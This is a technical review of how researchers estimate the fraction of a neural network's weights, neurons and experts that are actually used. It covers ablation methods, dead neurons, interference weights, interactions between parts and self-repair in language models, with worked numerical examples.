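These percentages apply to one token at a time. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token, again 3.1 per cent. Chen and Yao recorded which experts ran over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of computer code. In most layers, every expert ran at least once on each kind of text, and no layer had more than one that never ran. The used fraction of the experts is therefore about 3 per cent for a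 single token and over 99 per cent for half a million tokens.

Which experts ran depended strongly on the material. Chen and Yao ranked the experts in each layer by how much weight the router gave them, separately for code and Wikipedia text. When the model processed code, the top half for code received 81.3 per cent of the router's total weight, but the top half for Wikipedia received only 38 per cent. Together, the two halves contained 198 of the 256 experts. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia text might therefore conclude that many of the experts used for code were spare capacity.

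*PRIME* (2026) uses a looser definition of "unused" and puts 24.5 per cent of the experts in an earlier model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a "near-zero usage" category on one dataset. The contrast with Chen and Yao's result could come from the model, the data or the difference between "near zero" and "never".

Rarely active experts can still be necessary. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept only the most active 75 per cent of its experts, its performance on mathematical reasoning fell by more than 10 per cent. Some active experts, however, may be dispensable. Chen and Yao ran four experts per layer instead of eight and tested the model on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model's score fell by 4.65 percentage points when the remaining four experts had the full weighting of the original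 eight, but by only 0.35 points when Chen and Yao reduced that weighting.

So the performance lost by removing the same number of experts depended heavily on how the remaining experts compensated. It also depended on the measure, since the weighting that gave the lowest perplexity did not give the best MMLU score. Chen and Yao calculated that 2,000 questions could reliably detect only differences of about one percentage point or more, even when both versions answered the same questions. Their result is therefore compatible with no loss, but it can't establish that the loss is below, say, a tenth of a point.

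### Biological tests and their network counterparts

The main kinds of evidence about DNA each have a rough counterpart in neural networks.

| Evidence about DNA | Closest network counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical activity | Non-zero activation | The connections show whether an activation can reach the output |
| Knocking out a gene | Ablation | Ablation usually happens after training, while an animal may develop without the gene |
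| Conservation across species | Pressure from the training loss | Networks have no family tree of related species |
| Harmful DNA | Weights that raise the loss | Researchers can calculate the loss exactly on any chosen text |

Activity is weak evidence of function in both fields. Doolittle and colleagues use the term "mere effects" for consequences that play no significant part in how an organism works, such as the colour of blood. The firing of unit F in the eight-unit network is similar, because the unit has no route to any output. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their activations are almost never exactly zero, and nearly every neuron counts as active unless the researcher sets a threshold. ENCODE's result likewise depended on what counted as a biochemical signature.

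The comparison between knockout and ablation is closer, but an organism that grows up without a gene may compensate for the loss during its development. To imitate this, a researcher would have to retrain the network without the part. That would show whether learning the task requires the part, rather than whether the trained network relies on it.

Harmful weights are easier to identify than harmful DNA. A weight is harmful on a text if removing it lowers the loss there. The same weight may lower the loss on another text, so the label "harmful" applies only to the stated inputs, just as a gene can be harmful in one environment and useful in another.

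Researchers who study neural networks avoid several obstacles that biologists face. They know the loss through which training acts on every weight, while nobody can write down a formula for an animal's fitness. They can also copy a network, remove any part of the copy, and run both versions on the same inputs, so any difference in output beyond rounding error comes from the removal. They can delete half the weights and restore them a moment later.

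There is also less reason to expect useless parts to accumulate in a network than in a genome. Transposable elements fill genomes by copying themselves, whereas developers fix the number of weights before training. Some weights may still go unused, because a network starts with all its weights in place, usually at random values, and training does not necessarily give each one a function.

Conservation has no direct counterpart in neural networks. Two networks with different random starting values have no common ancestor, and the tenth neuron in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. The saved copies from a single training run do form a line of descent, but only one, and it has no obvious counterpart of neutral DNA.

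### Weight decay as a substitute for conservation

One possible substitute comes from weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training. If nothing in the loss opposed this pull, an unneeded weight would fade, much as DNA without a function loses its original sequence. Training relies on gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analyse a common training method called AdamW. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes a weight w at each step according to

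new w = w − η × m/√v − η × λ × w.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. m and v are running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. The decay is "decoupled" because it is a separate term that is not divided by √v.

If a weight never gets a gradient, the middle term is zero, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the share of the weight that remains is

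0.99997^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

The weight halves about every 23,000 steps and ends at about 5 per cent of its initial value. The learning rate usually falls during training. If it falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, the exponent is half as large, and 22 per cent of the weight remains.

A weight can still be large after long training without having been useful, because of gradient noise. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so a weight with no effect on the average loss can still get random gradients. AdamW divides each update by √v, roughly the typical size of these gradients, so even very weak noise can move the weight by full-sized steps.

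Kosson and colleagues calculate the weight size at which noise and decay balance. In a simplified version without running averages, a random step of typical size η adds η² to the average of w², while the decay multiplies that average by (1 − ηλ)². The two effects cancel when the average of w² is about η/(2λ), which is 0.0015 with the same values as before. The typical size of the weight is the square root of this, or about 0.039. With no gradient at all, a weight that starts at 0.02 would shrink to 0.001, but with pure noise it would typically end up almost twice as large as it began.

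Large useful weights may not stand out either. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so scaling all of that layer's weights up or down by the same factor doesn't change the loss. The gradient is then perpendicular to the vector of the layer's weights. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a similar balance from this geometry, without assuming that the gradients are pure noise. In such layers, the overall size of the weights is a poor guide to how useful they are.

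A better test would check whether the loss opposes the decay. If training has settled and the loss is holding a weight at 0.05, the average of m/√v must be −λw, or −0.005, to cancel the decay. The average gradient is then only 1/200 of the typical single-batch gradient. Averaging over 40,000 independent batches reduces the random error to the size of this signal, and 160,000 batches reduce it to half that. This takes a lot of computation, although a researcher can freeze the network and measure all the weights at once. A clear result would show that the loss keeps the weight away from zero, but the network might still work without it.

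### A form to fill in before measuring

Researchers should settle the six choices before they see the results. Otherwise they can easily pick a tolerance or a set of inputs that gives the percentage they expected. The example below is for a language model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

| Choice | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Active, necessary alone, part of a sufficient set, or favoured by training | Part of a sufficient set |
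| Unit | The kind of part, the total number, and how many the test covers | Neurons; 36,864; all of them |
| Inputs | The source, the number, and how the researcher chose them | One million tokens, half Wikipedia text and half code, chosen at random from material outside the training data |
| Performance measure | The quantity, and whether it refers to correct answers or to the original outputs | Average loss on the token that actually came next, in nats |
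| Tolerance | The largest acceptable change, for each part or for the whole set | A rise of 0.05 nats for the whole set, on each kind of text |
| Replacement | The new value, and whether the other weights may adjust | Zero; no retraining |

The result then fits into one sentence: "Of the ___ [units] in ___ [network], ___ per cent are ___ [criterion] on ___ [inputs], when removed parts are replaced with ___ [replacement] and we accept a change of up to ___ [tolerance] in ___ [performance measure]." For a sufficient set, "at most" should come before the percentage unless the search has ruled out every smaller set.

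## Removing weights one at a time and measuring the effect

Before removing any weights, a researcher can run the network on a large sample of text and look for parts that are never active. This test takes the least computation. The researcher can then skip those parts and remove the remaining weights one at a time. A large network has too many weights to test individually, so most studies estimate the effect of removing each one and measure it directly for only a few.

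### Neurons that never fire

A dead neuron is one that never fires on a large sample of inputs. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted the dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They used over 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never fired. The share for the whole model was much lower because the second half of the network had practically no dead neurons.

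A neuron that stays silent on a sample of text may still fire on other text. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that each respond to only a few tokens, such as the variants of "weather". A neuron that responds only to those variants looks dead in any text that doesn't mention the weather. If a neuron fires on a fraction q of tokens, the chance that it stays silent for n independent tokens is about e^(−qn). For a neuron that fires once in 10 million tokens, that chance is 90 per cent after one million tokens and 14 per cent after 20 million. Silence on real text is weaker evidence that a neuron is dead than silence on the same number of independent tokens, because rare words cluster in a few documents.

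The measured share of dead neurons can only fall as the sample grows. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons inactive on one example of a task were inactive on every example. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features. Counting within a single batch often marks rare features as dead, so the study uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens.

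Few neurons may fire on each token even if nearly all of them fire sometimes, as with the experts in mixture-of-experts models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti et al., 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using a penalty on neuron activity. On average, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer then fired on a given token, and test scores barely fell.

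We can sometimes tell from the weights and bias alone that a ReLU neuron never fires. Suppose a model rescales each layer's input x so that its length is never more than R. For a neuron with weight vector W, W·x is then at most R times the length of W. If this bound plus the bias is below zero, the neuron cannot fire on any input.

Newer counts of dead neurons differ greatly between models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets of questions and reviews. Most of these models use smooth activation functions, so they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a small activation can still matter if the next matrix multiplies it by large weights.

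*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to two models trained with the Muon method. It counted a neuron as dead if its activations were below 5 per cent of the typical size in its layer and it received almost none of the training signal.

| Model | Part examined | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion weights (Voita and colleagues) | Worst layers | Over 70% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights (Singh and Sajjad) | First, middle, last layer | 23.35%, 0.24%, 0.14% |
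| Phi-2 (Singh and Sajjad) | First, middle, last layer | 21.51%, 0.00%, 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B (Singh and Sajjad) | First, middle, last layer | 0.05%, 0.00%, 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, two sizes (Singh and Sajjad) | First, middle, last layer | 0.00% in each |
| Rnj-1 (Dewulf and colleagues) | All layers | 1.1% (5,633 of 524,288) |
| Laguna-XS.2 (Dewulf and colleagues) | First layer | 28.6% (2,341 of 8,192) |

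In models where dead neurons are common, they are concentrated in early layers, so the share of dead neurons in one layer can be many times the share in the whole model. Dewulf and colleagues repeated their counts on four collections of ordinary text, code and mathematics, and over 99 per cent of the dead neurons were the same each time. This suggests that most of them are not specialised for particular subjects, although Dewulf and colleagues call their analysis of these two models preliminary.

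Dewulf and colleagues' explanation is that, in some layers, Muon can keep giving very small updates to neurons that already receive weak gradients, so those neurons never recover. In their experiments, giving every neuron in these layers an update of equal size prevented neuron death. Evci deliberately killed individual neurons by giving them a very high learning rate for part of training, and most stayed dead afterwards. The share of dead neurons thus depends on the training method as well as on how much the task requires.

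### Tokens that training never showed

Untrained embeddings are the second thing to screen for. A language model stores a row of weights, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up only the rows for tokens in its input. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row gets no gradient from the lookup. The row then keeps its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if training uses weight decay. At 4,096 weights per token, 1,000 such tokens account for 4.1 million weights that have no effect on text without those tokens.

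The model uses a separate row of output weights to score each token as a possible continuation. Training adjusts this row at every position, even for a token that never appears, to make that token less likely. These weights have an effect, because without them the model would waste probability on the token. Some models use one table for both input and output, so none of its rows is completely untrained.

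If the training text is public, counting its tokens is enough to find the untrained rows. Otherwise, similarity among the output rows may help identify them, because training pushes the rows for absent tokens in similar directions, which tends to make them alike.

### What to put in place of a removed part

After screening, the researcher ablates the remaining parts one at a time. There are four common choices for the replacement value:

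- Zero.
- The part's average value over a reference set of inputs.
- The value that the part takes on another input, chosen at random (resampling).
- The constant that gives the lowest loss, which a researcher finds by optimisation.

Two hypothetical neurons show how much the choice of replacement matters. The first always has an activation of 10. The network adds a second number, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs yes if the sum is at least 11. The second neuron has an activation of 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and the network outputs yes if the activation is at least 0.5. The table shows how often the output is wrong after each replacement.

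| Neuron | Zero | Average | Another input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 | 10% | 90% | 18% | 10% |

If we tolerate 15 per cent wrong answers, replacing each neuron's output with zero makes the first neuron necessary and the second dispensable. Replacing it with its average makes the first dispensable and the second necessary, and replacing it with the best constant makes both dispensable.

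A neuron whose output never changes carries no information, but the rest of the network can still depend on its constant contribution. Similarly, each transformer block adds its output to a running sum that later blocks take as input, so zeroing an irrelevant part can give those blocks sums unlike any that occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to be kept to maintain good performance when the removed ones were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with their averages.

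The second neuron shows that replacing a neuron's output with its average can still do damage. Its average is 1, a value it never takes, and the network responds as it would to a yes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this kind of damage spoofing, because the replacement passes false information to the rest of the network. The best constant reduces spoofing as far as any replacement that ignores the input can, because the loss under random replacement is an average of the losses under individual constants and can't be lower than the lowest of them. Some spoofing may remain, because every constant may pass false information to the network.

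These replacements also work for single weights. Setting a weight w to zero removes its whole contribution w·x, where x is the incoming activation. Setting it to zero and adding w times the average of x to the bias removes only the part that varies with the input. Evci replaces whole units with their average activation and defines a unit as dead if this hardly changes the loss. By that definition, the neuron that always has an activation of 10 is dead, although it is active on every input.

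Zero suits someone who wants to delete the weight from a file and change nothing else. The best constant is a better test of whether the network uses the information a part carries, but it requires a separate optimisation for each part. The researcher also has to choose the constant using text other than the test text, or the part will look less important than it is.

### Estimating the effect from slope and curvature

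A network with 2.9 million weights would need 2.9 million separate runs over the test text to measure every removal. Calculus gives a cheaper estimate. If a weight changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by approximately

gd + ½hd²,

where g is the gradient, or the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and h is the curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes. Removing the weight means changing it from w to 0, so d = −w. The estimated change in loss is

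−gw + ½hw².

One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training uses anyway, gives g for every weight at once.

At a minimum of the loss, all the gradients are zero and only ½hw² remains. LeCun, Denker and Solla's 1989 pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, uses this term as a weight's saliency. As Evci notes, they showed that saliency can rank weights better than size alone. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01, and another is 0.1 with a curvature of 2. Their saliencies are 0.00125 and 0.01, so by this measure the smaller weight matters eight times as much.

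Trained networks are not always at a minimum. If the second weight has a gradient of 0.15, the first term is −0.015 and the estimate is −0.005, so removing the weight should lower the loss. Optimal Brain Damage would not predict this decrease, because its score can't be negative when the curvature is positive.

The method also treats each weight separately. A full description of the curvature includes a number for every pair of weights, which is more than eight trillion numbers in a network of 2.9 million weights. Leaving out the pairs makes the calculation possible, but the method then misses weights that back each other up or cancel each other out.

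The estimate can also be badly wrong for a single weight, since it uses only the shape of the loss near the weight's present value. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the right token's score exceeds the wrong one's by the value of a single weight, 8. The right token then has a probability of 99.97 per cent. The slope and curvature of the loss are both about 0.0003 in size, so the formula predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.013 nats. Removing it actually makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69 nats, over 50 times the prediction. The approximation is therefore good for sorting large numbers of weights, but important cases need an actual removal.

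### A small model written out as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, estimated the effect of removing each weight and measured it directly for a sample of weights. They trained a single-layer transformer with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million weights on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that guesses evenly among all 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary, so training reduced the loss by 4.94 nats.

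Turner and colleagues wanted weights that connect things a person can recognise. They fitted a transcoder, a second network that imitates the block of neurons using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. The transcoder is not perfect, so they added a correction to make the output exactly match the original model's.

They then calculated virtual weights. In the original model, the token "IN" has a vector of 256 numbers, and each possible next token has another on the output side. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a virtual weight, which is the direct effect of "IN" on that next token's logit, the score the model turns into a probability. The model has six families of virtual weights, with 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text).

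| Family | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Which inputs attend to which | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

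The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of original weights.

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate this as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to a single logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

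where s is the activation at the source and p is the probability of the target token. This is a descendant of the Optimal Brain Damage score, with the sensitivity of the model's predictions in place of the curvature of the loss.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is set to zero, and it is negative if removing the weight lowers the loss. For the same kind of weight, the change at one position is

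ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the target token actually comes next.

Suppose a virtual weight adds 2 to the logit of "E", and the model gives "E" a probability of 10 per cent. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.91 nats when "E" comes next and lowers it by 0.09 nats when another token does. If "E" comes next 10 per cent of the time, the loss rises by 0.11 nats on average, so the weight is helpful. If "E" comes next about 4.5 per cent of the time, removing the weight leaves the average loss unchanged, and below that the weight is harmful. The weight's effectiveness is ½ × 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 nats whichever token comes next.

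A large virtual weight can have almost no effect if the model never assigns its target a high probability. Turner and colleagues give an example from the model's completion of the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the right token is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only do harm. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token. Turner and colleagues call weights that are irrelevant or harmful in this way interference weights.

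Size is sometimes a good guide to whether a weight is helpful. In a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights favoured Chinese characters and were among the most helpful. Across the model, though, effectiveness was a much better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Effectiveness also gives no natural boundary between used and unused weights. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, it varied by ten orders of magnitude without any clear gap. The researchers could still remove many weights at little cost, starting with the least effective:

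| Share removed | Rise in loss on new text | Share of what training gained |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 nats | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.0107 nats | 0.2% |
| 85% | 0.0702 nats | 1.4% |

When they kept only 1 per cent, about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

### How many of the virtual weights help

Measuring helpfulness takes much more computation, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose removing a weight usually shifts the loss at a token by about 0.0001 nats in either direction, but the average effect is only a hundred-millionth of a nat. It would then take about 400 million tokens for the average to be twice its standard error. Turner and colleagues therefore tested a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, each on a billion tokens.

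In this sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent were dead, which leaves 39.7 per cent with a negative average. An appendix gives 6,750 weights with non-zero helpfulness, which would make the dead share slightly higher, at 13.1 per cent. Only 4.8 per cent of all the virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero, so the count of dead weights depends on the measure.

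The uncertainty from sampling is small. For a share of 47.6 per cent in a random sample of 7,765, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.476 × 0.524 / 7,765) = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. But this margin doesn't allow for errors in the measurement of each weight. Imagine that none of the live weights had any real effect and the measurements were pure noise. Half of them would still have a positive average, which is 44 per cent of the whole sample. Most of the 47.6 per cent could therefore be noise, as far as this count alone can tell.

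The excess over 44 per cent is real, since 54.5 per cent of the live weights had a positive measured effect, more than seven standard errors above one half. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower the measured effect, truly helpful weights outnumber truly harmful ones by about 8 per cent of all weights. This difference doesn't show how many there are of each.

A significance test for each weight gives a better answer. Turner and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for every weight in the sample and counted those whose interval lay entirely above zero. If the measured effects were pure noise, about 2.5 per cent of the live weights, or some 170, would pass. They report that the helpful share is still tens of per cent, far more than chance would produce.

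Because a statistically significant effect can still be negligible, Turner and colleagues also compare each interval with a range of effects small enough to treat as zero. One yardstick for that range is the 4.94 nats gained in training divided equally among all the virtual weights, or 0.000000015 nats each. A weight counts as helpful only if its whole interval lies above the range, and as practically zero only if its whole interval lies inside it. Some weights remain uncertain, and calling them unused would claim more than the measurements show.

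A small share of the weights provides most of the total benefit. The most helpful 2.43 per cent (about 8 million virtual weights) account for 90 per cent of the summed positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent (about 45 million) account for 99 per cent. The 2.43 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on only about 189 sampled weights, and a few very helpful ones could shift it considerably.

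The effects of removing weights one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing many together. If the sample is representative, the positive effects of all the virtual weights add up to about 6.1 nats, more than the 4.94 nats that training gained. The measurements therefore also do not show that the top 2.43 per cent could deliver 90 per cent of the performance.

### Why these percentages don't apply to the original weights

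Turner and colleagues point out that no change to the original parameters removes only one virtual weight. Removing the link from "IN" to "utions" would require changing the vector of at least one of the two tokens, which would also change that token's links to thousands of other tokens.

A small example shows how far the two counts can differ. Suppose a model has to repeat whichever of five tokens it receives, but has only two numbers to represent each token. It spaces the five vectors evenly around a circle and uses the same vectors for input and output, which gives 25 virtual weights. The five weights that link a token to itself are correctly 1. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so the ten links between neighbours have a weight of 0.31, and each of them raises the score of a wrong token.

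Removing any of those ten virtual weights would improve the predictions, so 40 per cent of the virtual weights are harmful. Yet the model needs all five of its vectors, because a token without its vector would have the same score as every other. Likewise, 70 per cent of the virtual weights in the Anthropic model are nearly useless, but this doesn't mean that 70 per cent of its 2.9 million parameters are. Many interference weights exist because the model has to fit a large number of connections into 256 dimensions, which can happen even when every parameter is in use.

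### When a single original weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed original weights instead, to find out whether a short rule can describe when a particular weight matters. They tested two sparse models, trained so that 98 to 99 per cent of their weights were zero, and two ordinary dense ones. In each model, they randomly sampled the non-zero weights in the blocks of neurons.

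Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a second language model. The second model wrote up to 100 short programs, each implementing a possible rule such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

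Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only on tokens where the rule applies cuts the rise to 0.0001 nats, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens cuts the rise to 0.00085 nats, those tokens account for 15 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of 90 per cent and 100 − 15 = 85 per cent, so it scores 85 per cent. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 75 per cent and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

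| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The checks on new text matter most for the dense models. In Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, 12 per cent of the sampled weights seemed to have a clear role, but almost none kept it over ten further samples. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages, because using a different language model to write the rules changed some rates by up to 30 points. The paper's abstract also gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent.

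These fractions don't measure how many weights are used, because a weight can be important without having a simple rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a weight that helps the model avoid closing a quotation too early. Rules that used only the current token failed completely, but one that also used the previous eight tokens scored 83 per cent. The method could not handle rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

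The sizes of the effects are more relevant to the used fraction. Across the four models, the effect of removing one weight ranged from more than a thousandth of a nat to less than a millionth, which is too small to distinguish from numerical noise. The sparse models had a substantial group of weights with effects above one ten-thousandth of a nat. The dense story model had very few such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none.

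A tiny effect from removing each weight alone doesn't show that the weights of a dense model are inert. If removing any one of the 70 million weights in Pythia-70m raised the loss by a millionth of a nat, and these effects added up, the total would be 70 nats, several times the loss of a model that guesses at random. A tolerance of a millionth of a nat per weight is therefore too loose to rule out a large combined effect, and this experiment cannot distinguish useful weights from useless ones below that level.

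## When weights back each other up or cancel out

Removing weights one at a time can give a count that is too low or too high. In the eight-unit network, this method undercounted the two copies, A1 and A2, because neither looked needed, and overcounted the cancelling pair, B-plus and B-minus, because both did.

### The effect of removing a pair

Let Δ(i) be the rise in loss from removing part i alone, and Δ(i, j) the rise from removing i and j together. The interaction between them is

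I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j).

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to changes in a model's logits. The table shows the interaction for four simple relationships, in arbitrary units of damage.

| Relationship | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two links in a chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
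| Cancelling pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Two parts of a network cancel out if removing both does less damage than removing one. A negative interaction alone doesn't prove this, because two parts that work in sequence also interact negatively. Removing one already breaks the sequence, so removing the other does no further harm, even though the network needs both.

Pairs can also miss a backup. If a network has three copies of a part, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero. The damage appears only in the interaction of all three, which is

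Δ(i, j, k) − Δ(i, j) − Δ(i, k) − Δ(j, k) + Δ(i) + Δ(j) + Δ(k).

The formula extends to groups of any size. The effect of removing a group is the group's own interaction plus the interactions of all the smaller groups within it.

The size of an interaction depends on the performance measure. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two weights each add 4 to the right token's lead in logits. Removing either weight cuts the lead from 8 to 4, and removing both cuts it to 0, so the interaction in logits is zero. But removing either weight raises the loss by 0.018 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.69, so the interaction in loss is 0.66 nats. A researcher who measures only loss might conclude that the weights are backups for each other, even though their effects on the logits add.

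### Too many combinations to test

A network with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ possible subsets. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing all of those pairs is feasible. The 2.9 million weights of the small Anthropic model would form about 4.2 trillion pairs.

Testing random pairs is a poor way to find backups. If every neuron in a layer of 10,000 had exactly one copy in that layer, only 5,000 of the 50 million pairs would be copies, or one in 10,000. A researcher who tested 3,000 random pairs would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding even one, and could easily conclude that the layer has no backups when half of its neurons are spare.

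Removing larger random groups works better. If we remove a random 10 per cent of that layer, we lose both members of about 50 pairs in one run. This doesn't show which neurons are the copies, but how the damage grows with group size can indicate that copies exist. If the effects added up, removing 20 per cent would do twice as much damage as removing 10 per cent. With copies, it removes four times as many complete pairs and does about four times as much damage.

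Another method, the Shapley value, divides the total damage among the parts. The researcher removes the parts one at a time in a random order, records how much each removal adds to the damage, and repeats this for a few thousand orders. Averaging the results estimates each part's share without testing every subset. Two copies each get half of the damage from losing both, and each member of an isolated cancelling pair gets zero. Converting these shares into a used fraction still requires a threshold.

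Gong and colleagues use a more targeted test. They remove a group that they know to be important, then compare the effect of removing each remaining part with the effect of removing the same part from the intact model. The difference combines all the interactions between the part and the removed group. For 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 evaluations.

### Self-repair in language models

A part of a language model can raise a token's logit by adding to it directly or by influencing later parts. The amount it adds directly is its direct effect. If we remove the part and no later part responds, the logit should fall by that amount. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the fall is often much smaller. The researchers studied a model with seven billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one attention layer's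 output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

When they did this in the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer increasing its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. The rest came from blocks of neurons that normally reduce the logit of the leading token and now reduced it less. At layer 23 of 32, changes in later layers accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between prompts, and almost all of the response came from these blocks.

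Self-repair of this size can easily change a count. If a layer adds 0.5 to a logit and later layers restore 70 per cent of it, removing the layer lowers the logit by only 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.2, the layer would count as unneeded.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated the test with single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They found no simple rule, such as later layers restoring 70 per cent of the lost effect.

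They did find two mechanisms. One is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running sum by a number S, which is proportional to the size of the sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The existing logit gains

(S/S′ − 1) × logit.

If the logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the gain is 0.3, enough to offset most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30 per cent to rescaling, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another. They treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head had its largest direct effects, S′ was smaller than S in about 91 per cent of cases when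 they substituted the head's output on other text, and in all cases when they substituted zero.

The other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, involves neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the separate damages, or 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = +0.7. Two copies also give a positive interaction, although here the neuron opposes the head instead of duplicating it. The single removals distinguish the two cases, because removing an idle copy changes nothing, while removing an opposing neuron raises the logit.

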